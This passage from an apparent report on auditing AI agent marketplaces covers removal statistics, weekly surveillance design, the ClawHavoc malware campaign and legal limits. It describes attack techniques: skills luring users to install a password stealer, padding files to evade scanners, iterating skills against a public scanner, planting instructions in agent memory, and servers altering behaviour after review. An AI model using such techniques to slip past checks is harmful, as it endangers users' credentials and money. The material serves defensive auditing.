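With a crawl every 14 days, a GPT that is online for three days has a 3 in 14 (21%) chance of being found. The real chance is slightly lower because no crawl finds everything in the store.

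Suppose publishers upload 1,000 malicious skills over a year, and the store removes 700 of them after three days and the other 300 after 60 days.

| | Uploaded in the year | Seen in crawls every 14 days | Online on an average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed after 3 days | 700 | 150 | 6 |
| Removed after 60 days | 300 | 300 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 55 |

The store removed 70% of the malicious skills within three days. But two thirds of the malicious skills found by repeated crawls lasted 60 days, as did about nine in ten of those found by a single crawl. An auditor who didn't correct for this overrepresentation of long-lasting skills would think the store removes them much more slowly than it does.

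Faster moderation can also look like a drop in attacks. If the store started removing all 1,000 skills after three days, the crawls would find about 214 of them instead of 450, even though publishers were uploading just as many. Users would be safer, but the lower count would not mean that attackers had lost interest.

Crawling more often would help, but each of GPTracker's rounds involves 10,000 searches. If a store can sort listings by date, an auditor could check the newest ones every day and the rest every two weeks. She could also run crawls in pairs, one day apart, and calculate the daily removal rate from the share of listings that disappear between them, separately for new and old listings.

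### How long bad listings last

The average age of listings at removal is a poor measure of how long listings last, because it leaves out those still online. Statisticians call these listings right-censored, meaning the auditor knows they lasted until her final crawl but not how much longer they will last.

A survival curve makes use of this partial information. For each period, the auditor calculates the share of listings that survived it, counting only those she could observe for the whole period, and multiplies the shares together:

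S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃) × …

Here n is the number of listings she could observe in a period and d is the number that disappeared. In this invented example, she follows 1,000 misused GPTs, some of which she found too recently to observe for all three periods.

| Days since first seen | Observed | Disappeared | Survived the period | Survived so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | 1,000 | 200 | 80% | 80% |
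| 14 to 28 | 600 | 60 | 90% | 72% |
| 28 to 42 | 400 | 20 | 95% | 68.4% |

After the first period, 800 GPTs were left, but the auditor could follow only 600 of them through the second. An estimated 31.6% disappear within 42 days. Dividing the 280 that disappeared by all 1,000 would give 28%, which is too low because it treats the recently found GPTs as though they had survived all 42 days. Leaving out the 340 with incomplete records would give 42%, which is too high because it drops only GPTs that were still online.

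The method assumes that GPTs with incomplete records disappear at the same rate as the others. This assumption would be wrong if, for example, OpenAI had become stricter and was removing newer GPTs faster.

An auditor knows only that a removal happened between two crawls, so the removal date is interval-censored. Using the later crawl date, as GPTracker does, overstates lifetimes by about a week on average. This error is small for a GPT that lasts a year but large for one that lasts ten days. It is better to record both the last day the GPT was seen and the first day it was missing, and to use a method that accepts intervals, such as Turnbull's estimator.

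GPTs that disappeared before the first crawl cause a different bias. GPTracker started 76 days after the GPT Store opened, so any opening-day GPT it found had already survived 76 days. An auditor who measures lifetimes from creation should count such a GPT only from age 76 days. Counting it from day zero would make early removals look rarer than they were.

### Why a listing disappeared

A dead link doesn't reveal who was responsible, as the chapter on crawling explained, but the pattern of disappearances can offer clues:

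- **Platform action.** GPTs from unrelated builders that break the same rule disappear in the same round, especially after a report or a change of policy.
- **The builder's choice.** One GPT disappears while similar ones stay, and the builder's other GPTs are unaffected. A replacement may appear under another name.
- **A privacy setting.** The same identifier becomes public again later. If it never does, the auditor can't distinguish this from deletion.
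- **A broken link.** A skill's marketplace entry is still there but the repository behind it has moved or gone. The auditor can check the two separately.

These clues can be misleading. In *Custom GPT Completely disapeared*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Philippe_Plourde complained of losing every custom GPT in one day and wondered whether it was because their company had 30 people on a plan with 28 seats. The post doesn't make the cause clear. But if those GPTs had been public, an outsider who saw them all disappear together might well have assumed that OpenAI had banned the builder.

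Across a whole store, comparing groups is more reliable than guessing why each GPT disappeared. If 30% of rule-breaking GPTs disappear in a given period, compared with 5% of ordinary GPTs of similar age and popularity, enforcement probably accounts for about 25 of those 30 percentage points. This estimate assumes that builders in both groups delete their own GPTs equally often, which may be false, since someone who has just promoted a scam has a reason to remove the evidence.

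An experiment would give a better answer. The auditor could report a random half of her list, wait two weeks, and then report the rest. The delay would leave some abusive listings online for longer, so it is defensible only for minor violations.

### Four ways to measure change

| Study | Design | Edits | Removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 16 crawls, two weeks apart | Latest edit before each crawl | Within about two weeks |
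| Zhang and colleagues | Weekly captures of a directory and of the 500 most popular GPTs | Changes between weekly captures | Within a week, if the directory is up to date |
| Stein | One snapshot of each MCP server, plus monthly downloads | Not tracked | Not tracked |
| Hereiz and colleagues | One search, plus the full history of each repository | Every saved change | Not tracked |

Zhang and colleagues followed three GPT stores over ten months. Their weekly captures can date changes more precisely than GPTracker can, but they cover the 500 most popular GPTs, and the GPTs on that list change. The share that revealed their instructions rose unexpectedly between 10 and 17 April 2024. Either the GPTs had changed or different ones had entered the list. An auditor can tell which by comparing only the GPTs listed in both weeks.

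They also found that the number of GPTs in two outside directories grew quickly until May 2024 and then levelled off. Their weekly captures of one directory ended that month, so a change in data collection might explain part of its plateau. But the other directory, whose data came from its owner, levelled off too, and GPTracker's creation dates also show a slowdown.

Only 25% of the GPTs had received updates. This is compatible with the many edits that Shen and colleagues saw from May 2024 onwards, since a quarter of several hundred thousand GPTs is still a large number.

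Stein recorded the tools on older MCP servers as of 1 October 2025 and those on newer servers as of 1 February 2026, so the study can track new servers and changes in downloads, but not changes to a server's tools. If a server from 2024 added a tool for sending email in September 2025, the study treats it as having had that tool from the start. The measured rise of action tools from 27% to 65% of downloads must therefore come from people downloading different servers. If servers also tended to add action tools over time, the early figure is too high and the real rise was steeper.

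Hereiz and colleagues searched GitHub once, on 2 April 2026, for repositories of Claude Code plugins and downloaded the complete history of each. Git stores these histories and dates every commit, so they could reconstruct six months of editing without crawling during that time. Commits that changed a plugin rose 8.8-fold, from 2,923 in October 2025 to 25,618 in March 2026, and the number of skills rose 22-fold, from 1,776 to 39,287. Part of this growth came from new projects, as developers created 1,102 of the repositories in the first three months of 2026, compared with 525 in the three months before.

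The 8.8 could be too high or too low. A repository created in October and deleted in January wasn't there to find in April, so the early counts are too low and the growth looks faster than it was. But the ten-star minimum excluded many of the newest repositories, which makes the later counts too low.

### Breaks in the series

A rate can change sharply between two crawls for reasons unrelated to publishers, such as a change of base model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the GPT-5.1 models became unavailable in both ordinary chats and GPTs on 11 March 2026, while Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o in custom GPTs until 3 April. Two auditors who tested the same GPT in late March from different kinds of account may therefore have been testing different models.

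*Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that after GPT-5.6 arrived, a GPT no longer used data from an outside service when answering the user's next message. This is only one user's report, but such a change could easily affect a test of how GPTs handle personal data.

Builders also react to new models. The wave of edits in 2024 began around 13 May, when OpenAI introduced GPT-4o and more tools for GPTs. An auditor who compared April with June would have struggled to separate the effect of the new model from that of the edits. Her best option is to test the same GPTs just before and just after a model change, and analyze the unedited ones separately.

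A change in OpenAI's policy can also shift the violation rate. An auditor who saved the old listings can apply the new rule to them and recalculate the whole series. If she kept only the totals, she has to apply both the old and new rules to one crawl and use the ratio of the results to adjust the earlier rates. This works only if the ratio was about the same in the past.

Replacing the classifier causes the same problem, and some auditors will soon have to replace theirs. Blanco reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-5, o3 and four related models from its API on 11 December 2026, the day it retires custom GPTs. Auditors who classify listings with one of these models should run both it and its replacement on the same few thousand listings before then.

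Announced dates aren't always a reliable guide to when a change took effect. Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026) notes that OpenAI first said Enterprise workspaces would lose the ability to create GPTs on 25 September, then changed the date to 26 October. An auditor should check when new GPTs actually stopped appearing.

### What to save before custom GPTs disappear

OpenAI has closed a store before, discontinuing the original ChatGPT plugins in April 2024, according to Coursera. Yan and colleagues had classified 1,038 of those plugins, according to Hereiz and colleagues. The GPT Store has far more listings, and researchers have studied it for several years.

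Data on GPTs have been growing less useful in stages. By 18 August 2026, people with personal accounts could no longer create GPTs, so the number of new ones fell for reasons unrelated to demand. A GPT also becomes read-only once its builder has migrated it, which ends its record of edits. On 11 December, nearly all the remaining GPTs will disappear. In a survival curve, the auditor should treat them as right-censored at the last crawl before then. Otherwise, the curve will fall almost to zero on that date, as if OpenAI had removed every GPT for breaking the rules.

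She should also make a final crawl just before the deadline, whatever her usual schedule. A crawler that kept to GPTracker's two-week interval would make its last full crawl on 2 December and miss the final nine days.

Some data series could continue with plugins, but only for GPTs whose builders migrate them. Blanco explains that only the creator can migrate a GPT and that unpublished changes are lost. OpenAI also warns that people who could use a public GPT won't necessarily have access to its replacement. To list a plugin in the public directory, the developer has to submit it to OpenAI for review. Listed plugins will probably have a lower violation rate than the GPTs did, because abandoned and dubious GPTs are less likely to be migrated and pass review. The lower rate would reflect this change in the population and wouldn't show that builders were behaving better.

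Auditors will have to restart their data series on what GPTs send to outside services, because custom actions don't migrate. Digital Matters expects builders to need a developer to replace them, probably with an MCP server. According to OpenAI, changes to a skill or to the plugin's metadata require a new upload of the plugin, but changes to an MCP server reach users without one. An auditor who tracks only new uploads would therefore miss some changes in what a plugin can do, so she should also save each server's list of tools.

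Before 11 December, researchers who still have access to GPTs should save:

- **Metadata for every GPT they can find,** especially the configuration of its actions, which won't exist in the plugin.
- **The history of each identifier,** with the dates when the crawler first saw it, last saw it and first found it missing.
- **Builder IDs in coded form,** using the same code for the same builder each time. This protects people's identities but still lets researchers find builders who re-create removed GPTs.
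- **Conversations with a random sample of GPTs,** along with the date, the type of account and the model. At the message limit that Shen and colleagues faced in 2024, four accounts could send about 9,000 prompts in the final week.
- **Pairs of GPTs and plugins.** A builder who has migrated a GPT can open both versions until the deadline. Researchers could ask volunteers to send the same prompts to each, which would show how far results from the old store apply to the new one.

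## Turning audits into continuous safety surveillance

Repeated crawls show how a store has changed. Surveillance also requires noticing a rise in risk soon enough for somebody to act on it, so an auditor needs to decide in advance which result counts as an alarm, who will check it and whom to tell.

### A weekly routine

Here is one workable design for a store of skills. Researchers and security firms have already tried most of its parts separately. Each week, the auditor does the following:

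1. Rescan a fixed panel of, say, 2,000 skills, to catch harmless ones that turn malicious in an update.
2. Draw a fresh random sample from the whole store, to estimate the current share of malicious skills.
3. Scan every new or changed skill with static analysis.
4. Run about 300 skills in a sandbox, chosen mostly by risk.
5. Have people review the flagged skills.
6. Compare the results with the alert rule.
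7. Report confirmed malware to the platform.
8. Check whether the platform acted on earlier reports.

The panel can't replace the fresh sample because the panel goes out of date quickly. Xiong and Zhang found that most of the skills visible on ClawHub in June 2026 were created within a two-month period, so a panel drawn before that period would have missed them. Picking skills that will last is also hard. After accounting for a skill's age, Xiong and Zhang found no simple feature, such as size or download count, that reliably predicted whether it would stay listed.

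The sandbox places should go mainly to skills that many people use, that can spend money or run commands, or that come from new accounts. On ClawHub, the top 10% of skills received 46.93% of all downloads, so testing popular skills covers a lot of use for little effort. But about 100 of the 300 places should go to randomly chosen skills, because an attacker who works out the selection criteria can avoid meeting them.

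The auditor also needs a fixed set of a few hundred saved skills to test the scanner. If the scanner flags more of these skills than it did last week, it has changed. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes what can happen without such a check. Perspective API is a Google service that many researchers used to score text for toxicity. Google sometimes retrained it without announcing the change. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, 49% fewer counted as toxic.

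### Noticing a rise from 0.3% to 0.6%

Suppose a store has 70,000 skills, 0.3% of them malicious, and receives 5,000 new or changed skills a week. ClawHub's automated review gave almost the same rate of malicious skills in May 2026. The auditor wants to know if this rate doubles, so she sets an alarm that goes off by chance in about 1.1% of weeks when nothing has changed.

| Skills sampled per week | Malicious, at 0.3% | Malicious, at 0.6% | Alert at | Chance of noticing in the first week |
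|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 9 | 18 | 17 | 62% |
| 5,000 | 15 | 30 | 25 | 84% |

With 5,000 skills, she would notice the doubling within two weeks about 97% of the time and have a false alarm roughly once every 20 months. This assumes that she knows the usual rate well from earlier rounds. If she could only compare one week with the week before, she would need nearly 11,000 skills in each for the same error rates. Missing malware also makes the doubling harder to notice. If she finds only 80% of the malware, whether or not the rate has doubled, her chance of noticing in the first week falls from 84% to about 76%, even with a suitably lower threshold.

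Sampling new uploads gives an earlier warning than sampling the whole store. It takes 210 extra malicious skills to double the rate in the whole store. If they all arrive in one week, more than 4% of that week's uploads are malicious, and a random sample of 300 of those uploads would include about 13 malicious skills, where an auditor would normally expect one.

A sensible alert rule therefore has more than one trigger:

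- At least 25 of the 5,000 sampled skills are malicious.
- One account, or several accounts with nearly identical files, publishes more than 20 skills in a day.
- A confirmed malicious skill has more than 1,000 downloads, or a skill on the panel turns malicious.

The figures of 20 and 1,000 are judgement calls. The second trigger should prompt a quick human review, since some honest publishers also upload in bulk. She should check this trigger daily, because waiting a week would give an attack too much time.

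### The reviewers' workload

The number of people needed for continuous surveillance depends mostly on false alarms. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) applied a scanner to 66,157 ClawHub skills collected on 20 April. The scanner flagged 2,473, and reviewers confirmed 627 of those as malicious. It therefore flagged about 2.8% of the skills not confirmed as malicious. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 skills with 15 malicious ones would produce about 156 flags.

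The times below are assumptions. Two people read each flagged skill in the random sample, since those verdicts determine the rate.

| Task | Readings per week | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged skills in the random sample, two reviewers | 312 | 10 | 52 |
| Flagged skills among new or changed ones, one reviewer | 156 | 10 | 26 |
| Sandbox logs | 300 | 5 | 25 |
| Random skills that the scanner passed | 100 | 10 | 17 |
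| Total | | | 120 |

That is three full-time jobs, not counting the time needed to write reports and answer complaints from publishers. Computing is a much smaller problem, as *Do Not Mention This to the User* needed only one server.

The last task is worth keeping even though it will rarely find anything. Over a year it covers 5,200 skills, and if none were malicious, the auditor could conclude that the scanner was probably missing fewer than about 40 malicious skills in the store at any given time.

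When reviewers fall behind, they should finish the random sample first. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), the technical report behind Snyk's count of 76 confirmed malicious skills, says the team did not have time to review everything its detectors flagged. A count of confirmed malicious skills can therefore rise just because a team adds a reviewer.

### Reporting, and checking what happened

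A useful report gives the skill's identifier and version, a hash (a short fingerprint of the files), the harmful lines and the evidence from the sandbox. After reporting a skill, the auditor should check more than its page. *From Instructions to Exploits* followed up the 627 malicious skills on 15 July and found only 23 still identifiable in ClawHub's registry, 19 labelled malicious and four suspicious. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show who removed the others or when.

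Removing a skill from a registry also leaves copies elsewhere. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* reports that ClawHub's official copy on GitHub kept malicious skills that the registry had deleted. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (November 2026) described a campaign whose malware was still in 487 public repositories after the original account was gone. The check should therefore cover downloads, known copies and new listings with similar text.

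### ClawHavoc as a test

The ClawHavoc campaign of early 2026 is a good test of this design because several firms recorded it almost day by day. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) explains that the attackers uploaded skills that looked like wallet trackers, YouTube tools or updaters. The instructions told users, under "Prerequisites", to install another program first. On Macs, that program was Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

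The timeline below also uses OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, and Underhill's *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | First known malicious skill | Antiy |
| 27 to 29 January | 28 malicious skills published | OpenSourceMalware |
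| 31 January | Mass uploads begin | Antiy, OpenSourceMalware |
| 1 February | Koi discloses 341 malicious skills among 2,857 | Koi, Antiy |
| 2 February | 314 skills from one account analysed, all malicious | VirusTotal |
| 3 February | OpenClaw's community announces manual removals | Antiy |
| 5 February | 1,184 malicious packages counted in ClawHub's history | Antiy |
| By 9 February | ClawHub scans skills with VirusTotal | Underhill |
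| 16 February | Koi's total reaches 824, in a store of over 10,700 | Koi |

The counts look contradictory mainly because they measure different things. Koi found 341 malicious skills in one audit of the store and had found 824 in total by 16 February. Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including those already removed. Antiy's figure is older than Koi's 824, so the three figures aren't stages of one growing total. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives the impression that they are by stating that later reporting put the total at 1,184 as the investigation widened.

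Antiy traced its 1,184 packages to twelve accounts:

| Account | Malicious packages | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| hightower6eu | 677 | 57.2% |
| sakaen736jih | 390 | 32.9% |
| moonshine-100rze | 60 | 5.1% |
| zaycv | 19 | 1.6% |
| aslaep123 | 14 | 1.2% |
| jordanprater | 10 | 0.8% |
| noreplyboter | 4 | 0.3% |
| Five others | 2 each | 0.8% together |

The first two accounts published 90% of the packages. OpenSourceMalware's list of 386 skills from seven accounts doesn't include sakaen736jih, and it has 354 skills for hightower6eu, about half of Antiy's figure. Antiy may have counted several versions of one skill as separate packages, or found uploads that others missed. OpenSourceMalware describes the 28 early skills and the 386 as separate groups, but its list for the 386 includes the account behind the first uploads, so adding the two would probably count some skills twice.

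The twelve accounts may belong to fewer than twelve attackers. ClawHub required only a GitHub account at least a week old, so one person could have run several.

ClawHub announced removals about a week after the first malicious upload, but only two days after Koi's disclosure. The clean-up was incomplete. On 5 February, Antiy could still reach all 60 packages from moonshine-100rze, which together had 14,285 downloads. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake ClawHub tool that disappeared on 3 February while a near-copy stayed up and gained almost 100 installations.

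### What the design would have caught

The weekly sample would have been too slow. If the auditor had drawn it on 26 January, her next one would have been on 2 February, a day after Koi's disclosure. A daily scan of new uploads could have found the first skills four or five days before Koi published, provided it checked their instructions. No antivirus engine flagged a skill called "Yahoo Finance", because it contained almost no code, but VirusTotal's language-model analysis recognized the instruction to download and run a program from an untrusted source.

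The bulk-upload trigger would probably have gone off on 31 January. One account published 28 versions of an "auto-updater", so a reviewer could have read one and automatically compared the rest with it.

Earlier detection might still have achieved little. OpenSourceMalware contacted ClawHub's administrators and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, several times. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, Steinberger replied that he was too busy to address the problem. An auditor should therefore agree on a contact and a deadline with the marketplace before an emergency, and have another way to warn users. Koi, for example, released a tool that lets an agent check a skill against Koi's list of malicious skills before installing it.

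A random sample is more likely to miss malicious skills when there are few of them. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five that ClawHub hadn't blocked. If those had been the only malicious skills in a store of 70,000, a random sample of 5,000 would have included at least one only about 31% of the time. One of the five downloaded its malware from a server that ClawHavoc had used, so an auditor should also search new uploads for known malicious addresses, including encoded ones.

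That skill also best shows why it is necessary to check whether a platform has acted. Another security company, JFrog, had disclosed it in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May. Its author had added 22 MB of padding to one file, which can make a scanner skip the file as too large. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

### Who could run it

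| Operator | Access | Incentives | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | New uploads, account data and the power to remove skills | Wants a safe store, but also growth and a good reputation | As long as the store exists, though it can change its methods at any time |
| Academics | Mostly public data | Rewards for new findings, few for repeating a measurement | Often ends with the project |
| Security firms | Public data and files from customers | Alarming findings help sell products | Good while the subject attracts customers |
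| Governments | Public data, sometimes with powers to request more | Public protection, within current political priorities | Depends on a mandate and a budget |

ClawHub's own checks have become much stricter. According to OpenClaw, the first VirusTotal scan ran after a skill was published. ClawHub approved skills judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones, blocked downloads of malicious ones, and rescanned all active skills daily. By the May snapshot, according to Koc and colleagues, skills were checked before they entered the catalogue. The three scanners in their comparison supply evidence to ClawScan, the review system that produces ClawHub's verdicts and a summary called a skill card. A digital signature was planned next.

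The check evidently had gaps, because Unit 42 found one malicious skill in May with no verdict and another that ClawScan had passed. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub has since added Tencent's A.I.G scanner. That scanner can't read compiled Python files, so for now ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them. This seems wiser than skipping files that a scanner can't process.

A platform is better placed than any outsider to block a skill before anyone installs it. But the platform is also judging its own store, and ClawHub hides low-confidence findings from the public. ClawHub does let others repeat much of its scanning. The software directory pkg.go.dev lists ClawScan as a tool anyone can run, with settings that match ClawHub's own scanners. An independent auditor could use it to check ClawHub's verdicts, but an attacker could also use it to keep editing a skill until it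 passed.

Commercial incentives can determine who gets protection. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic offers its add-on marketplace to companies on its Team plan but reserves malware scanning of the add-ons for Enterprise customers. The Enterprise plan has a 20-seat minimum, so a ten-person company would have to pay for ten extra seats.

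Outside audits are useful even in stores that use scanners. Wang and colleagues found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that advertised security checks. They reported everything they had confirmed, but were still waiting for the platforms to respond when they wrote their paper. Academics can publicly embarrass a store with their findings, but few can pay three reviewers indefinitely. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to shared measurement systems is how little credit researchers get for maintaining them.

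Security firms were the fastest to investigate ClawHavoc, and some have kept going. VirusTotal had analysed just over 3,000 skills by early February, and *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878. These skills were submitted to VirusTotal, so they aren't a random sample of any store. VirusTotal also supplies one of ClawHub's scanners, and Koi's report ends by advertising Koi's product, which Palo Alto Networks, the owner of Unit 42, now lists among its own. These commercial interests are a good reason to ask for identifiers and evidence that others can check, though they don't make the findings false.

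### The UK's monitoring trial

Governments often only pass on warnings. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) did this on 4 February, three days after Koi's disclosure. The UK AI Security Institute has gone further by collecting its own data on MCP servers. According to Stein, tracking payment tools is part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities.

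The trial checks for changes in what agents can do, not whether particular servers are malicious. Public tools can give an early hint of what larger companies will offer. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. This is only one example, but a regulator could use signals like it to decide which companies to question.

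The number of servers that can execute payments rose about 34-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, while the number of all public tools rose 36-fold over roughly the same period. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but payment capabilities may have grown no faster than everything else. The increase still matters to a regulator worried about the total number of automated payments, but one worried about agents moving into finance in particular would learn more from the share that can execute payments.

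The monitor has no alert rule yet. Stein leaves it to future work to determine how much agent activity would put the financial system at risk. The data don't show how much money the payment tools moved. Stein expects tool lists to become less informative as agents rely more on browsers and other general tools, and suggests tracking published skills as well.

### Permission, privacy and legal protection

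The rules that apply to a surveillance programme depend on the store and on what the auditor does.

| Rule or protection | Does it reach AI agent stores at the end of 2026? |
|---|---|
| Terms of service | Yes, for auditors who have agreed to them |
| Copyright and computer-misuse law | Yes, depending on the country and the method |
| EU data protection law | Yes, if the audit falls under EU law and handles data about identifiable people |
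| University ethics review | Sometimes, depending on the university and whether the research involves people |
| Legal safe harbour for researchers | Only if the operator has promised one |
| Article 40 of the EU Digital Services Act | Only for services the European Commission has designated as very large |

Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) lists breach of contract, copyright infringement and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act among the claims scrapers may face in the United States. Universities can be stricter than the courts. Harvard FASRC's *Web Scraping Policy*, for example, bars researchers from using its computers to scrape a site whose terms forbid it, unless they get written permission. Skills on ClawHub are relatively easy to study because the registry has a public API and, according to Koc and colleagues, a licence that permits redistribution. Studying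 ChatGPT through automated conversations is harder because it can break OpenAI's terms.

Test accounts should contain only invented data and have no access to anyone's real email or money. Even then, they can break a store's rules. OpenClaw forbids using automation to inflate download counts and rotating accounts to avoid review. A crawler that downloads every skill each week might add 52 downloads a year to a skill that nobody uses, so the auditor should download a skill again only when it has changed. The auditor should also get written permission before uploading fake malware to test the store's defences.

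Public listings can contain personal data and secrets. Before releasing their dataset, Koc and colleagues redacted 387 strings that looked like passwords or keys. Publishing account names also requires care. OpenSourceMalware's list of affected skills includes one that it describes as potentially legitimate. Unit 42 removed the publishers' names from its report. Ethics boards mostly review research on people, so they may not need to approve a scan of skill files, but they will probably want to review a study that records users' conversations.

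How long an auditor should wait before publishing a finding depends on the problem. If a well-meant skill has a flaw, the auditor should tell its developer first and allow time for a fix. If a skill is stealing passwords, any delay can mean more victims, so the auditor should report it at once and warn the public soon afterwards. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* similarly directs reports of malicious listings to ClawHub and reports of flaws in a skill's own code to its publisher. In February, ClawHub also began to hide any skill that three users had reported. This is fast, but three malicious users could hide a competitor's skill.

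*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. That promise would help most with tests that need an account, such as conversations with customized agents. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account.

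Article 40 of the Digital Services Act goes further, but for far fewer services. It lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. A separate provision gives qualifying researchers access to publicly available data. To be covered, a service must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and be designated by the Commission. Apple's App Store and Google Play are designated, but ClawHub is very unlikely to be large enough.

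The case of ChatGPT is less clear. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of its search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But designating ChatGPT as a search engine wouldn't by itself settle whether researchers could request data on its apps and plugins. An auditor who wants OpenAI's removal records for plugins would need to check which service the Commission's decision covers before designing a study that relies on Article 40.

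## What marketplace audits cannot see

Even with a platform's internal records, an auditor would study only the agents in that platform's store. Many customized agents are never listed in a store, and a listing shows only part of what an agent does.

### Agents without a listing

A company can restrict its GPTs to invited people or to its own workspace, where an outside auditor can't find them. But according to OpenAI, the company itself can retrieve conversations with its GPTs through the Compliance Platform and track their use on an analytics page, and a workspace owner can get the full inventory. When someone leaves the company, ChatGPT transfers their GPTs to a workspace owner and marks them as unassigned, so an internal auditor can also see which agents perhaps nobody is looking after.

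Outside researchers could ask several companies to run the same checks and share the totals. Companies that expect embarrassing results would probably decline, so the totals would understate the problems.

Agents built directly on a model's API are harder to study. An airline that wants a customer service agent can write its own instructions, connect a model to its booking system and put a chat window on its website, all without publishing a listing. Researchers can talk to that agent as customers, but not to one that approves refunds in the back office. Regulators have more power to request this information. Stein notes that some already monitor how much critical organizations depend on a few language models, and suggests also monitoring which tools those organizations' agents use.

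Skills can also spread without a marketplace. Because a skill is a folder, someone can copy it from a code repository or get it from a colleague by email, and the copy stays on their computer after the marketplace deletes the original. An employer can search its machines for SKILL.md files and compare them with known malicious ones. It should look for similar text as well as identical files.

Agents may increasingly write tools for themselves, and Stein warns that tool creation could then outpace human oversight. If an agent writes a tool for one task and deletes it afterwards, the only trace may be in the agent's log.

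### A download is not a run, and a run is not a harm

One account in the ClawHavoc campaign had 60 malicious skills on ClawHub, with 14,285 downloads in total. We don't know how many people they harmed. Downloads can overstate the number of users, and some people may have installed a skill and never used it, or ignored its instruction to install another program.

In general:

harms = downloads × share that someone runs × share of those that cause harm

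ClawHub's figures are consistent with about 143 infections, if 1% of the 14,285 downloads led to one, or with nearly 4,300, if 30% did.

The same tool can also be more dangerous in one agent than in another. Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on its configuration, not on its tools. A coding agent can ask for permission before every command or carry out a long series of commands from a single prompt. A tool for deleting files has the same listing in both cases, but the user gets a chance to stop a mistaken deletion only if the agent asks first.

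An auditor could measure actual use by recruiting volunteers who let her record which skills their agents load and which tools the agents call. Even a few hundred volunteers would show roughly what share of installed skills people ever run. But the volunteers would probably be unusually interested in security and might avoid the skills she most wants to know about. She would need separate evidence of harm, such as incident reports.

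### Instructions, remote servers and memory

A clean scan doesn't prove that a file is safe, even if an auditor can read it. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a harmless test skill passed every scanner its makers tried in June 2026.

Some parts of an agent aren't available to scan. Researchers have gotten most of the GPTs they tested to reveal their instructions, but usually couldn't compare the answer with the original. The model might leave out a paragraph or invent one. Asking in several separate chats helps expose invented text, which is likely to vary, but it won't expose a paragraph that the builder has told the GPT to always leave out.

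A remote service is harder to audit because the auditor sees only what it sends back. She can give each service a different invented email address and watch what arrives. If spam reaches an address she gave only to one scheduling service, that service either shared the address or lost control of it. If nothing arrives, she has learned very little, since a company can store or sell data without anyone emailing the address.

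Auditors usually test with new accounts, so they can easily overlook an agent's memory, the information it keeps between conversations. An agent that someone has used for a year may have stored details about her divorce and her employer, and could send these details to an outside service. A malicious skill might also save an instruction in the agent's memory, where the instruction remains after the user deletes the skill.

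An auditor can look for this by comparing the agent's memory before she installs a skill, after she uses it and after she removes it. She should also run some tests on accounts with several weeks of invented history. The comparison works best when the agent stores its memory in ordinary files. If the provider stores it, she can check only what the provider shows her.

### Changes after approval

Voice assistants had this problem before AI agents did. For *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), Lentzsch and colleagues collected 90,194 skills (voice apps, not folders of instructions for an AI agent) from seven of Amazon's national Alexa stores. Amazon reviewed each skill before publishing it, but the code that decided how the skill responded could run on a server the developer controlled. The study showed that a developer could change this code after approval so that the skill asked users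 for information it had not requested during review.

A demonstration showed that developers could change an agent's behavior through a server they control, but not that many had done so. A crawl couldn't have detected these changes because the listing looks the same before and after. Remote MCP servers and ChatGPT apps have the same weakness, since their developers also control the server. Agent skills can change too, and a report in August 2026 described cloned skills that later became harmful.

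The remedy is fairly simple for skills. Users can install a fixed version and scan each update before accepting it. For a remote server, the user's software can save a copy of every tool's description and ask for approval again if one changes. Neither measure would catch a server that changes its behaviour without changing its descriptions.

The auditor can only keep testing such a server, preferably from ordinary accounts and different internet addresses so that its owner doesn't recognize her. By the rule of three, she needs about 300 independent tests for a 95% chance of catching a server that misbehaves towards a random 1% of users.

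### Malware from a custom GPT in September 2026

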